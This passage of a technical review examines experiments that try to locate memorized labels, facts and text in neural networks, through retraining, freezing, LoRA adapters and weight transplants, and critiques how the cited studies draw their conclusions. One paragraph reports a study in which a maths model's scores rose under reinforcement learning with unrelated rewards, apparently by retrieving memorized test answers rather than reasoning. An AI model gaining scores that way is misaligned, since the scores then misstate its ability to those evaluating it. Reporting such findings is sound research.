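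We can conclude much less when retraining fails to recover the wrong labels than when it succeeds. Many settings of the layer's weights fit the clean images equally well, but only some of them, including the original weights, make the network return the wrong labels. Training on the clean images doesn't favor these settings over the others, so it may not recover the wrong labels even when the frozen layers contain everything needed to produce them.

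When layer 5 was retrained on MNIST, the network gave over 70% of the wrong labels partway through, but fewer than 10% by the end. The frozen layers had not changed in between, so they still held the information. An experimenter who looked only at the final score might have concluded that the network stored the wrong labels in layer 5.

Maini and colleagues saw similar peaks at other noise levels. They correctly state the rule that one high score during retraining is enough to show that a layer was not important, but a low score doesn't show that it was. Yet in their appendix, they call layers 4 and 5 "important" for memorizing mislabeled examples, which they can't conclude under their own rule.

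### The search for individual neurons

If no single layer holds the memorized examples, a small set of neurons spread over many layers might. Maini and colleagues took 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled CIFAR10 images and searched for the neurons responsible for the network's answer to each one. In most of the network they worked with channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at every position in the image. For each image, they zeroed the channel that mattered most for that image and least for others, then repeated this until the network's answer changed.

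A mislabeled image took 5.1 channel removals on average, and a correctly labeled one took 15.7. More than 90% of the mislabeled images needed fewer than ten. Removing channels for mislabeled images also did less damage to performance on the rest of the training set. The removed channels were spread across many layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image. Maini and colleagues conclude that a small number of neurons hold each memorized example, and they then designed a training method that chooses those neurons in advance.

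The search supports the weaker claim that these few channels are necessary. The difference between 5 and 16 could also arise because the wrong answer has a smaller lead over its rivals. The rest of the network still favors "frog", so a small loss of support for "truck" may be enough to change the answer. Baldock and colleagues found that predictions settled in late layers tend to have smaller leads, and mislabeled images are typically settled late. A retraining test on the remaining neurons would help separate the two explanations, but this experiment did not include one.

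A later experiment suggests that even a single neuron can hold both a general rule and memorized answers. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks with a single hidden layer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. The weights of a typical neuron, plotted against the input number, formed a wave with irregular deviations. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, the network answered new sums almost perfectly, even at the 80% error rate. The deviations mostly reproduced the wrong answers.

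Sorting whole neurons into one group for the rule and another for the wrong answers improved accuracy much less. In these networks, the same neurons contribute to both, so removing a neuron removes part of each. Separating the rule from the wrong answers required knowing in advance that the solution consists of waves, and nobody knows this much about most of what a language model learns.

### The same tests on language models

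In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) applied the method to text. They fine-tuned four 12-layer language models (BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. They changed 15% of the labels in each task.

They replaced blocks of consecutive layers, from one layer up to all 12, in two ways. In layer retraining, they reset the block to its weights from before fine-tuning, then trained it on clean examples with the rest of the model frozen. In layer swapping, they took the block from a second model fine-tuned on the original labels with the same random seeds. After swapping, the combined model misclassified only 0.3% of clean examples on average, so if it stops predicting the wrong labels, a poor fit between the two models' layers is unlikely to be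 the reason.

To check that the methods can find a known location, Dankers and Titov also trained models in which only two chosen layers could learn the task with the wrong labels. Swapping and retraining almost always identified one of those layers as the most important. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one on classifiers applied to the activations, did so only slightly more than 60% of the time. Dankers and Titov acknowledge that the check favours swapping and retraining, because it confines learning to whole layers, which is also what these two methods replace.

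In ordinary fine-tuning, where every layer could learn, no single layer held the wrong labels. For most combinations of model and task, replacing the most influential layer removed less than 15% of them. In the two cases that Dankers and Titov examine most closely, removing all the wrong labels required replacing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Each layer is redundant alone, and their tests of blocks of layers showed that fairly large groups are mostly redundant too.

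To compare tasks, they summarize each result as a centre of gravity:

$$\text{M-CoG} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \alpha_i \, i$$

For layer swapping and retraining, the weight $\alpha_i$ is calculated from the share of wrong labels lost when layer $i$ is in the replaced block. This share is averaged over blocks of every size, then scaled so that the 12 weights add up to 1. The centre is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by $\alpha_i$. If every layer matters equally, the centre is 6.5. If the first six layers share 60% of the weight evenly and the last six share the other 40% evenly, it is $0.6 \times 3.5 + 0.4 \times 9.5 = 5.9$.

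This measure is coarse, because a centre of 6.5 can also mean that only the middle layers matter. Averaging pulls the centre towards the middle too, since a large block includes most layers and they all get similar credit. The ranking of the tasks is therefore more informative than the values.

That order is similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 between two models for layer retraining, where 1 means identical order. The results of swapping and retraining also agree closely. Early layers generally matter more than late ones, especially in tasks about the meaning or grammar of sentences. Later layers matter more in tasks such as sorting texts by topic. The better a model does on new examples of a task, the later the centre tends to be. In a 24-layer version of OPT, the order of tasks was similar, but the middle layers mattered most and the lowest ones much less.

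On the same models and tasks, the classifiers that read activations pointed to later layers than swapping and retraining did. So part of the disagreement between Baldock and colleagues and Maini and colleagues may come from their methods rather than their networks.

Dankers and Titov offer an explanation for why early layers matter. They tracked mislabeled examples through the layers and found that each moved gradually from its true class towards the assigned one. Replacing the bottom six layers of OPT with clean ones prevented this in every task, while replacing the top six did so in only a few. An example may already have moved too far by the time it reaches the top half. A low centre of gravity may therefore partly reflect the order of processing, because a change at the bottom affects every layer above it.

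### Later work on memorized text and answers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence that memorized answers come from late layers. They trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, using data in which 5% of the answers were wrong. For the mislabeled sums, they read off the first digit the activations favoured after each layer. After the third layer, it was the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. So the model still computes the true sum, and the last layer then replaces it with the memorized answer.

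The override still depends on earlier computation. In a second task, the model had to answer questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the activations, the model also got worse at producing the wrong answers it had memorized, even though recalling them shouldn't require identifying the mentor. Retrieval can therefore involve several layers even when the override appears in only one.

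Experiments on larger models mostly concern text that a model can recite word for word. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes conflicting results from earlier studies. Two point to the lower layers, but a third reduced recitation by disabling attention in the highest ones. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight's changes during training had helped Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights predict memorized passages. The contributions came from the whole network but were largest in the lower layers.

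Eichin and colleagues then zeroed a tiny fraction of the weights, which stopped the recitation while barely changing predictions on other text. In models of up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head was enough. This is good evidence that those weights are necessary for reciting the passages. But Eichin and colleagues did not retrain the models, so the remaining weights may still hold some of the text, as they did in Peng and colleagues' small transformer after its attention matrices were wiped.

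In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized test answers in a maths model with 7 billion weights. The model's scores had risen after reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to good reasoning, probably because the training gave it access to answers it had memorized earlier. They used activation patching, which here meant copying activations from the trained model into the base model. Copying MLP outputs restored much of the gain up to layer 20, but much less from layer 21 on. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval, but activation patching doesn't show that those layers store the answers.

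Maini and colleagues reset one layer and retrained it without the memorized material. None of these later studies repeats that test on a large language model.

### Are wrong labels a fair stand-in for facts?

A wrong label contradicts a rule that the network is learning at the same time. Maini and colleagues found that mislabeled and clean images pushed the weights of every layer in nearly opposite directions during most of the memorization. Most facts don't conflict with a rule in this way. For example, what a language model learns about other capitals doesn't contradict the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru, so the model has no competing answer to override. The late switch that Du and colleagues saw may therefore happen only with wrong answers.

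Memorizing a wrong label also differs from memorizing a fact because the model only has to assign one of a few classes to one exact input. To recall a fact, it has to pick one name from thousands, even when the prompt is reworded. Dankers and Titov warn that their results may not carry over to facts or recited text. In their review, earlier studies of facts point to different places, including the lower, middle and final layers.

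Maini and colleagues also ran an experiment on correctly labeled but unusual images, which a network that had not trained on them would get right less than half the time. These labels are closer to facts than wrong labels are, because they are true but hard to guess. The researchers reset each layer in turn and retrained it only on typical images. Whichever layer they reset, accuracy on the unusual images reached 100% at some point during retraining. The redundancy they found is therefore not limited to wrong labels, though these networks were still image classifiers choosing among ten classes.

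The inference from recovery would also work for facts, as long as the retraining data don't imply the missing fact. An invented person's birthday would meet that condition, but which country Paris is in might not, because a model could work it out from other sentences about Paris.

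## Freezing components during training

Two different experiments are called freezing. In one, the network starts from random weights and the frozen component keeps its random values throughout training. If the network still learns the task, the task doesn't require any learning in that component. In the other, the network is already pretrained and the frozen component keeps what it learned earlier. If the network can still learn something new, such as a fact or a passage of text, then the unfrozen components can learn it in combination with the frozen one.

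In both experiments, only the unfrozen weights can change, so the location of the new information is known in advance. Both therefore test whether training those weights is enough for the network to learn the information, although papers often present the results as evidence about where knowledge is stored.

### Training around random weights

*Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) describes an early experiment of the first kind on translation models. The researchers froze the attention, the MLPs or the embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token) at random values. They called a component essential if the model could perform well while the other components stayed random. They also replaced the frozen random matrices with identity matrices, which pass their input through unchanged, to check how much the random transformation itself contributed.

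In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary transformer with three restricted versions. Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at their starting values and trains everything else, including the value matrices. Frozen-MLP freezes the MLPs and trains all the attention weights. MixiT, short for Mixing Transformer, replaces the attention pattern with a fixed random one, so the proportions in which each position draws on the others don't depend on the input text.

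Two of their tasks require the model to look something up in its input. In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair, and must give the second. In the hopping task, it repeatedly finds the previous occurrence of a symbol and moves to the symbol after it. Given "adcada", the final "a" leads to "d", and that "d" leads to "c", so the answer after two hops is "c". Transformers usually solve such tasks with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

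| Task | Ordinary | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, up to 16 hops | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieval, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.80% | – | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Judging Yelp reviews | 90.55% | – | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Wikipedia text, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
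| Educational web text, log perplexity | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |

MixiT fails at retrieval completely. A model that picked one of the listed answers at random would score about 13%. Frozen-QK does almost as well as the ordinary model on both lookup tasks, and Dong and colleagues show an induction head that formed in it during training. Its gap on ordinary text is somewhat larger than it looks in the table. If the logarithms are natural, Frozen-QK's perplexity is about a third higher than the ordinary model's on Wikipedia and 12% higher on the web pages.

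An induction head can form even when its query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, are frozen. The head computes its queries and keys by multiplying those matrices by the residual stream, which training can still change, so freezing a component's weights doesn't freeze its behaviour. Dong and colleagues also prove that a single layer with random, frozen query and key matrices can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier positions, provided the inputs are bounded. In the proof, each head supplies a random attention pattern, and trained weights combine the patterns. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

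Dong and colleagues conclude that attention is largely responsible for in-context reasoning, the use of information given in the prompt. The contrast between Frozen-QK and MixiT supports this if "attention" means a mechanism that responds to the input. It doesn't show that the skill is stored in attention's query and key weights, because those were frozen in Frozen-QK. Training produced the induction head there by changing the embeddings, the value and output matrices or the MLPs. An ordinary transformer may well learn the same skill in its query and key matrices, so the skill's location depends on which weights were free to change.

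### Memorization with fewer trainable weights

Their second conclusion is that MLPs, together with attention, are the largest factor in memorization. This is based on a test with 262,144 random key-value pairs, which a model can learn only by memorizing them.

| Model | Pairs memorized | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
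| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

Freezing the MLPs reduced memorization by far the most, but it also froze half of the weights, while freezing the query and key matrices froze only 8%. If Frozen-MLP had stored 2.25 bits per trainable weight, as Frozen-QK did, it would have memorized about 38% of the pairs. So having fewer trainable weights explains a good part of the gap between Frozen-QK's 69% and Frozen-MLP's 19%, but not all of it. The embeddings were trainable in every version, so the 19% doesn't measure attention alone.

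The evidence for collaboration is that freezing the query and key matrices, which hold only 8% of the weights, causes a surprisingly large drop in memorization. This drop also depends on the size of the model. When Dong and colleagues chose the best settings for each version, including larger model sizes, the ordinary model, Frozen-QK and MixiT all memorized 100%.

A network can also fail because its frozen random weights interfere with the computation. Zhong and Andreas had earlier trained only the embeddings and output layer of a transformer, leaving everything between them random. When Dong and colleagues tried this on addition, accuracy was 100% with two layers but 23.53% with eight, because the random layers made the vectors for different tokens more and more alike. MixiT, whose random mixing is scaled to prevent this, still scored 100% with 16 layers. But MixiT also trains its MLPs,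 so the scaling may not be the only reason it did better.

Finding that freezing does no harm can also be misleading. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports that freezing attention at random values barely affected classifiers trained from scratch, except on one task, and improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its explanation is that training on labels alone makes little effective use of attention's weights. If so, attention might still be useful for these tasks with better training.

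### Training part of a pretrained model

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, ran the second kind of experiment to find which components a model needs to memorize text word for word. They took a partly trained Pythia model with 160 million weights and continued training it on its usual data, inserting new passages at regular intervals. The passages came from web pages published after the original data was collected. In one version only the MLPs could change, in another only the attention heads, and in a third everything could.

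When each passage appeared once per 50,000 training examples, neither the MLP-only model nor the attention-only model could recite any of the passages. When each appeared once per 10,000 examples, the MLP-only model recited 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the model with all its weights trainable. Huang and colleagues conclude that MLPs are "strictly necessary" for verbatim memorization, while the model can largely reuse the attention it already has.

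The second half of this conclusion is well supported at the higher frequency, where most of the memorization didn't require any change in attention. The first half is weaker. At the lower frequency, freezing attention prevented memorization just as freezing the MLPs did, so by the same reasoning attention would be strictly necessary there. The case for the MLPs depends on the attention-only model's result at the higher frequency, which Huang and colleagues show in a chart but don't discuss in the text.

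The two versions also differ in size. MLPs hold 35% of this model's weights and attention 17%, so the attention-only model had about half as many weights to train. That model is unlikely to have run out of space. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues inserted 4 to 10 passages of 256 tokens per run, which is at most about 41,000 bits at 16 bits per token, and attention has about 27 million weights. The size difference probably matters more for speed. When fewer weights are trained, each training step tends to change the output less, as in the earlier two-weight network. A component that learns too slowly to memorize a passage in the time allowed will look unable to memorize it at all.

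In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) give direct evidence that a transformer can store knowledge without MLPs. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details such as birthdays and employers chosen at random, and estimated how many bits of this information each model held. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, nearly every design they tried stored about 2 bits per weight, including one with no MLP layers. After only 100 exposures, ordinary GPT-2 models stored about 1 bit per weight, and removing the MLPs reduced this by a factor of more than 1.5.

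So attention can hold facts about as densely as MLPs can, but it seems to need more repetitions. This fits the Pythia results well, although a model built without MLPs may organise its attention differently from one pretrained with them. The evidence supports the claim that, in this Pythia model, training the MLPs memorized the passages much faster than training attention did, but "strictly necessary" is too strong as a general claim.

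### Facts that attention did not learn

A more recent experiment makes the advantage of MLPs look overwhelming. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. Learning new facts tends to damage a model's knowledge of old ones, so they wanted to teach the question format without teaching the facts. Qwen's MLPs have three matrices. "Gate" and "up" read from the residual stream, and "down" writes the result back. The last column gives accuracy on known facts left out of the training.

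| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Down matrices only | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Gate and up matrices only | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Whole MLPs | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |

When only attention was trained, the model learned the format but almost no facts. According to an appendix, training all of attention still allowed enough learning to cause forgetting, but the appendix gives no figures and the table contradicts this claim. Within the MLP, training only the gate and up matrices, or only the down matrices, also taught the model far less than training them together. Poor results from training one part alone therefore can't show that the part plays no role in storing facts during full training.

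Size is a problem here too, because Qwen's MLPs have over seven times as many weights as its attention, going by the model's published dimensions. The down matrices alone have more than twice as many weights as attention, and they learned only 8.6%. As with the pass mark in the two-weight network, accuracy may also hide partial learning. Attention may have raised the scores of many correct answers without making any of them the highest-scoring answer.

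### What a fair comparison needs

The two arms should have the same number of trainable weights. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports that the number of facts a small transformer can store grows in proportion to its number of weights, so an arm with twice the weights starts with an advantage. In Pythia, an experimenter could make the arms roughly equal by training only about half of the MLP layers in one and all the attention layers in the other.

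Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* comes closest to this control. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the whole pretrained model and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $W$ is the frozen matrix, $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The width of $A$ and $B$, called the rank, sets the number of trainable weights. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 has 0.25 billion weights and an MLP-only adapter of rank 128 has 0.24 billion, yet the attention-only adapter did clearly worse. Thinking Machines tried a range of learning rates for each condition, which rules out a poorly chosen learning rate as the explanation. The attention-only adapter also did worse in a second model and in reinforcement learning on maths problems.

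This is good evidence that MLPs are easier to fine-tune than attention for reasons other than size. But the training data covered instruction following and reasoning, so the result may not hold for isolated facts or recited passages.

Experiments also need to test several data frequencies. In the Pythia results, training only the MLPs looks useless for memorization at one copy in 50,000 but nearly sufficient at one in 10,000. If Allen-Zhu and Li had only the 100-exposure result, they might have concluded that attention stores facts poorly.

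The easiest control to leave out is the complementary run, which trains only the components that were frozen in the first run. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that adapting only the MLPs gave about the same balance of safety and reasoning ability as adapting both the MLPs and attention. That comparison doesn't include adapting attention alone, which might have done just as well.

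None of these experiments has all three controls. Huang and colleagues used two frequencies and both arms, but the sizes were unequal. Thinking Machines matched the sizes but didn't vary how often each item appeared in training.

### Where training can put something and where it does

Even a perfectly controlled comparison would only rank components by how well they learn. In 2020, for example, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos froze image classifiers at random weights and trained only the normalization parameters, the few numbers that rescale and shift each layer's activations. The networks learned to classify photographs far better than chance, but this does not show that ordinary classifiers store their knowledge in those parameters.

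In 2021, Lu and colleagues extended the idea to language models with frozen pretrained transformers. They froze GPT-2's attention and MLPs and trained only small parts, such as the input and output layers, on tasks unrelated to language. Good scores might mean that pretraining had taught the frozen layers something reusable, or that any large random network would work as well. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tests this by comparing six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B with six frozen random layers of the same width. The random layers did worse on all three tasks, and on one of them performance never rose above chance in 50,000 training steps. The Gemma layers had therefore learned something useful for the new tasks, though the tasks were learned in the parts outside those layers.

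Fine-tuning only chosen layers can also show where a change is effective or does little damage, but not where the old knowledge is stored. Lee and colleagues named this "surgical fine-tuning" in 2022 and found that the best layers to tune depend on what has changed. Early layers work best when images are blurred or noisy, and late layers when the labels change. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends the middle layers for language models, because tuning them disturbs existing abilities least. The measured advantage is small. Perplexity on one test was 14.54, compared with 14.70 when every layer was tuned.

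Some recent papers still infer where knowledge is stored from which components can learn it when trained alone. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) trained adapters to memorize documents, then tested them without the document in the prompt. On questions about one collection, an MLP-only adapter scored 0.207 and an adapter on both attention and MLPs scored 0.208. Attention-only adapters were consistently the weakest. The paper describes this as consistent with factual memory being stored in the MLP. This has to be true of the MLP-only adapter, because it changes nothing else. The adapter on both could have reached the same score with much of the memory in its attention part.

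Transformers sometimes learn to store facts in attention even when an MLP is available to store them. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), the researchers gave transformers MLPs that already contained the facts and needed a special accuracy measure to tell whether a model was using the MLPs or memorizing the facts in its attention weights. They got the models to use the MLPs reliably by changing the architecture, which included freezing attention's value and output matrices so that they passed information through unchanged.

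Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that attention holds some of the knowledge in ordinary models that are close to their storage capacity. In GPT-2's design, about two thirds of the weights in each layer belong to the MLP. If a model stores 2 bits per weight overall and attention stores nothing, the MLP weights must store about 3 bits each, which is more than Allen-Zhu and Li measured in any of their models. This argument doesn't apply to a model with plenty of spare capacity, which could store everything in its MLPs.

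Freezing is more useful for checking other methods, because researchers know which weights could have changed. Dankers and Titov used it this way when they confined learning to two layers. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) also trained only part of a model, attention's query, key and value matrices, then intervened on the output of each attention and MLP block and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. The MLPs' weights had never changed, but the MLPs still accounted for 58.4% of the effect because they process whatever attention writes to the residual stream. A reader who didn't know which weights had been trained could easily have concluded that the fine-tuning was stored in the MLPs.

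To find out where ordinary training stores knowledge, the experimenter has to train all the components together and separate them afterwards. For the document adapters, that would mean training one on both attention and MLPs, then switching off its attention part. If the model could still answer the questions, the MLP part would be sufficient even when training could have used either part.

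## Transplanting weights from a fine-tuned model into its base

One way to separate the effects of components that were trained together is to copy some of the fine-tuned weights into the base model and test whether it then shows the fine-tuned behaviour.

### How few weights are enough

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with roughly 100 million weights, on 13 text-classification tasks. For each task, they looked for a small set of weights that would carry the skill into the base model. In terms of the hybrid formula, they wanted the mask that minimizes

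$$\mathcal{L}\big(\theta^{A} + \gamma \odot (\theta^{B} - \theta^{A})\big)$$

where $\theta^A$ is the base model, $\theta^B$ is the fine-tuned model, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the hybrid's error on the task. Only a limited number of entries in $\gamma$ may be 1. A mask of zeros and ones can't change gradually, so during the search they let each entry take any value in between. They started from the weights that had moved furthest in fine-tuning and adjusted the mask for 100 steps, while the two models' weights stayed fixed.

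With the larger of two training-set sizes, hybrids that took only 0.01% of their weights (fewer than 8,500) from the fine-tuned model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on every task. Transplanting the same number of weights, chosen because they had moved furthest during fine-tuning, worked much worse. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that distance moved is a poor guide to importance.

The 95% figure slightly overstates how well the graft works, partly because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. In the QNLI task, for example, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and guessing is right half the time. The hybrid scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%, so the graft kept 96% of the accuracy but 91% of the improvement over guessing. With the smaller training sets, the graft kept only 93% or 94% of the accuracy on three of the 13 tasks.

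Because the search minimizes error, it could learn some of the task by choosing weights, much as training does by changing them. Choosing 8,500 weights out of 85 million can encode about 125,000 bits, far more than the labels of a few thousand training examples contain. The search was short, which limits how much it could learn, and the grafted models did better than the fine-tuned ones on some related datasets, which would be odd if the mask had merely fitted the training examples. A stricter control would be to run the same search on the weight changes from an unrelated task.

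The chosen weights can also learn the task. When Panigrahi and colleagues reset them to their base values and trained only those weights, the model scored 87.4% on QNLI, better than the graft. But on SNLI, another dataset about how two sentences relate, the retrained model scored 66.4% and the graft 80.1%. So the same few thousand weights met the tests for sufficiency and learnability, but with different values, which made the model behave differently on new data.

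Neither test shows that the fine-tuned model needs these weights. Other sets of weights might work equally well, just as either weight sufficed in the two-weight network with a threshold of 0.5. Testing whether the model needs them would mean resetting the 8,500 weights to their base values and checking whether the fine-tuned model then fails.

A fine-tuned model can also have a skill without any small set of its weights being sufficient for it, depending on how it was trained. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain gradient descent in their main experiments. When they trained on a single task with AdamW, a more elaborate and very common training algorithm, no small graft performed well. Small grafts performed well again when they added a penalty on the total movement of the weights, or when they trained on eight tasks together, even without the penalty. In the eight-task model, each graft helped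 mainly its own task and similar ones.

### Swapping weights at one word

The token-by-token mask of Nief and colleagues allows an experimenter to process an actor's name with fine-tuned weights and the rest of the sentence with base weights. Attention still gives later words access to what the fine-tuned weights computed at the name. This method can show at which word the transplanted weights affect the output, which a fixed mask can't do because it applies to the whole text.

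The experiments used three datasets, each with 1,000 invented facts about films. One paired invented films with real actors, one paired invented films with invented actors, and one shuffled the casts of real films. Article and question templates turned each dataset into about 10,000 training texts. The four models were versions of Gemma 1.1, Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and Pythia with 1 to 3 billion weights.

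The main test was to complete a sentence such as "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the first token of the right co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Nief and colleagues chose this cut-off partly because hybrids sometimes ranked a common word such as "the" first. It is generous, but they report the same overall pattern with other cut-offs.

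The new facts reached the answer by two routes. In the first, called enrichment, fine-tuned weights process the actor's name and add information about the co-star to the residual stream at that position. The base model's weights can use this information later. In the second, called recall, base weights process the name, and fine-tuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last word.

Using fine-tuned weights at both places almost matched the fully fine-tuned model in all four cases. Recall alone reached 53% in Gemma and was also strong in Llama, but it was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment route.

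To test necessity, Nief and colleagues used fine-tuned weights everywhere except at the first actor's name and the last word. Accuracy fell to nearly zero, about the same as in the base model. The words in between, "starred in a movie", come after the name, so fine-tuned weights there could have retrieved the co-star for use at the last word. The successful transplants could not rule this out, but this test shows that the weights evidently did not do so when the name had been processed with base weights.

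When only the last word used base weights, three of the four models scored close to zero, so the last word's fine-tuned weights are close to necessary in those models. GPT-2 XL did much better. Nief and colleagues suspect that intermediate words can extract the co-star once the name carries the information.

The paper concludes that the two routes are necessary and sufficient, which is reasonable for these sentences. But the conclusion is about which positions in a sentence matter. The swap included every layer at each chosen word, so the experiment so far doesn't show which part of the network holds the film facts.

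### Which components hold the new facts

To find the components behind recall, Nief and colleagues needed a recipient model that could handle the test sentence but hadn't learned the answer. They made one using a known weakness of language models, the reversal curse. A model trained on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" usually can't complete the same sentence when it begins with Cage. They trained one model on pairs of actors, with each pair in only one order, so that it learned the format but not the reversed facts. They trained a second model on both orders, and it could complete the sentence starting with either actor.

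They then copied weights from the second model into the first, at the last word only. Copying only the MLPs and attention's output matrix worked nearly as well as copying the MLPs and all of attention. In Gemma and Llama, the last quarter of the layers produced most of the effect. Copying the MLPs without the output matrix lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

So the weights specific to these facts were mostly in late MLPs and in the matrix that determines what attention writes to the residual stream. The rest of attention made little difference because both models had already learned how to process this kind of sentence. Geva and colleagues had earlier found that disabling attention harmed factual recall more than disabling MLPs. The two results are compatible because recall requires attention to deliver the actor's name to the last word, but attention can deliver any name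 and need not change when the model learns a new film.

Because templates make the task artificially uniform, Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, each with five paraphrases. Transplanting the fine-tuned weights at the name and the last word again came close to full performance, and the complement again did no better than the base model. Each route alone was weaker than with the templates. The sample is small, and Gemma's training data may include mentions of some of the films from before their release, but the main pattern doesn't seem to depend on the templates.

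### Weight Patching: scoring each component

Sun and colleagues transplanted single attention heads and neurons to find which ones carry the ability to follow an instruction, such as answering in capital letters. Transplanting one neuron rarely changes a whole answer, so they needed a more sensitive measure than whether the model followed the instruction.

They ran the fine-tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it, then averaged the difference in the residual stream at one layer and position. The result is a direction associated with the instruction. They chose the layer where adding this direction to the base model did most to make it obey. Let $F(M,x)$ be the similarity between this direction and model $M$'s residual stream on prompt $x$. If $A$ is the base model, $B$ is the fine-tuned model and $A_c$ is the base model with component $c$ transplanted,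 the component's recovery score is the average over prompts of

$$\frac{F(A_c, x) - F(A, x)}{F(B, x) - F(A, x)}$$

Suppose the similarity is 0.2 in the base model and 0.7 in the fine-tuned one. If transplanting a neuron raises the base model's similarity to 0.3, the transplant has closed a fifth of the gap, so the neuron scores 0.2.

The score is graded, so it avoids the pass mark that made the two-weight example hard to interpret. But it measures an internal signal, which a model could have without following the instruction. Sun and colleagues tested behaviour separately by copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model, which restored a substantial part of its instruction following. They limited the study to six kinds of instruction because the directions for the others were too weak to use.

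Transplanting every neuron in turn is slow. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights it took 485,000 seconds, or more than five and a half days. A first-order approximation took five seconds:

$$F(A_c, x) - F(A, x) \approx \sum_{p \in c} \big(\theta^{B}_p - \theta^{A}_p\big)\, \frac{\partial F(A,x)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

The derivative is the rate at which the similarity changes as weight $p$ changes in the base model. Multiplying it by the weight's change from fine-tuning estimates that weight's effect, and the sum adds these estimates for all the weights in one component. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the derivatives for all components.

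The approximation works well for neurons in a small model but less well in larger ones. It found 80% of the 1,000 neurons with the highest exact scores in the 3-billion-weight model, 53% in the 8-billion-weight model and 49% in the 13-billion-weight model. For the top 20 attention heads, the overlap was about two thirds at every size.

One likely source of error is that a neuron in these models multiplies two signals, one from its gate weights and one from its up weights, so changing both has a joint effect that a sum of separate effects leaves out. Sun and colleagues recommend screening neurons with the approximation, then actually transplanting the best candidates. The transplants can reject false positives but can't recover neurons that the screening missed.

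### Why activation patching finds other components

In the capital-letters task, activation patching pointed to middle-layer heads, while weight transplants pointed to early neurons. For activation patching, Sun and colleagues gave both models the same prompt and copied a component's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model. The results probably differ because the heads' copied outputs carried a signal from the early neurons.

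If this is right, the early neurons should feed the middle heads. Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and estimated which neurons fed each one. In the 3-billion-weight model, the overlap between these neurons and those found by transplants averaged 35%, and was 54% for the best-matching head. This supports the explanation, though we should expect some overlap anyway because both methods tend to rank neurons higher when their weights changed a lot.

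The comparison between heads and neurons isn't quite even. They transplanted all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, but only a head's query and output matrices, because in many models several heads share the key and value matrices. Anything a head had learned in its value matrix would therefore not be transferred. This could account for part of the neurons' advantage, although it can't explain why the best neurons were early ones.

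Scoring components one at a time also has the weakness that Mueller describes. No single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, but disabling a fairly small group of them caused a sudden collapse. A low score is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning stored nothing important in a neuron.

### An old MLP with newer attention

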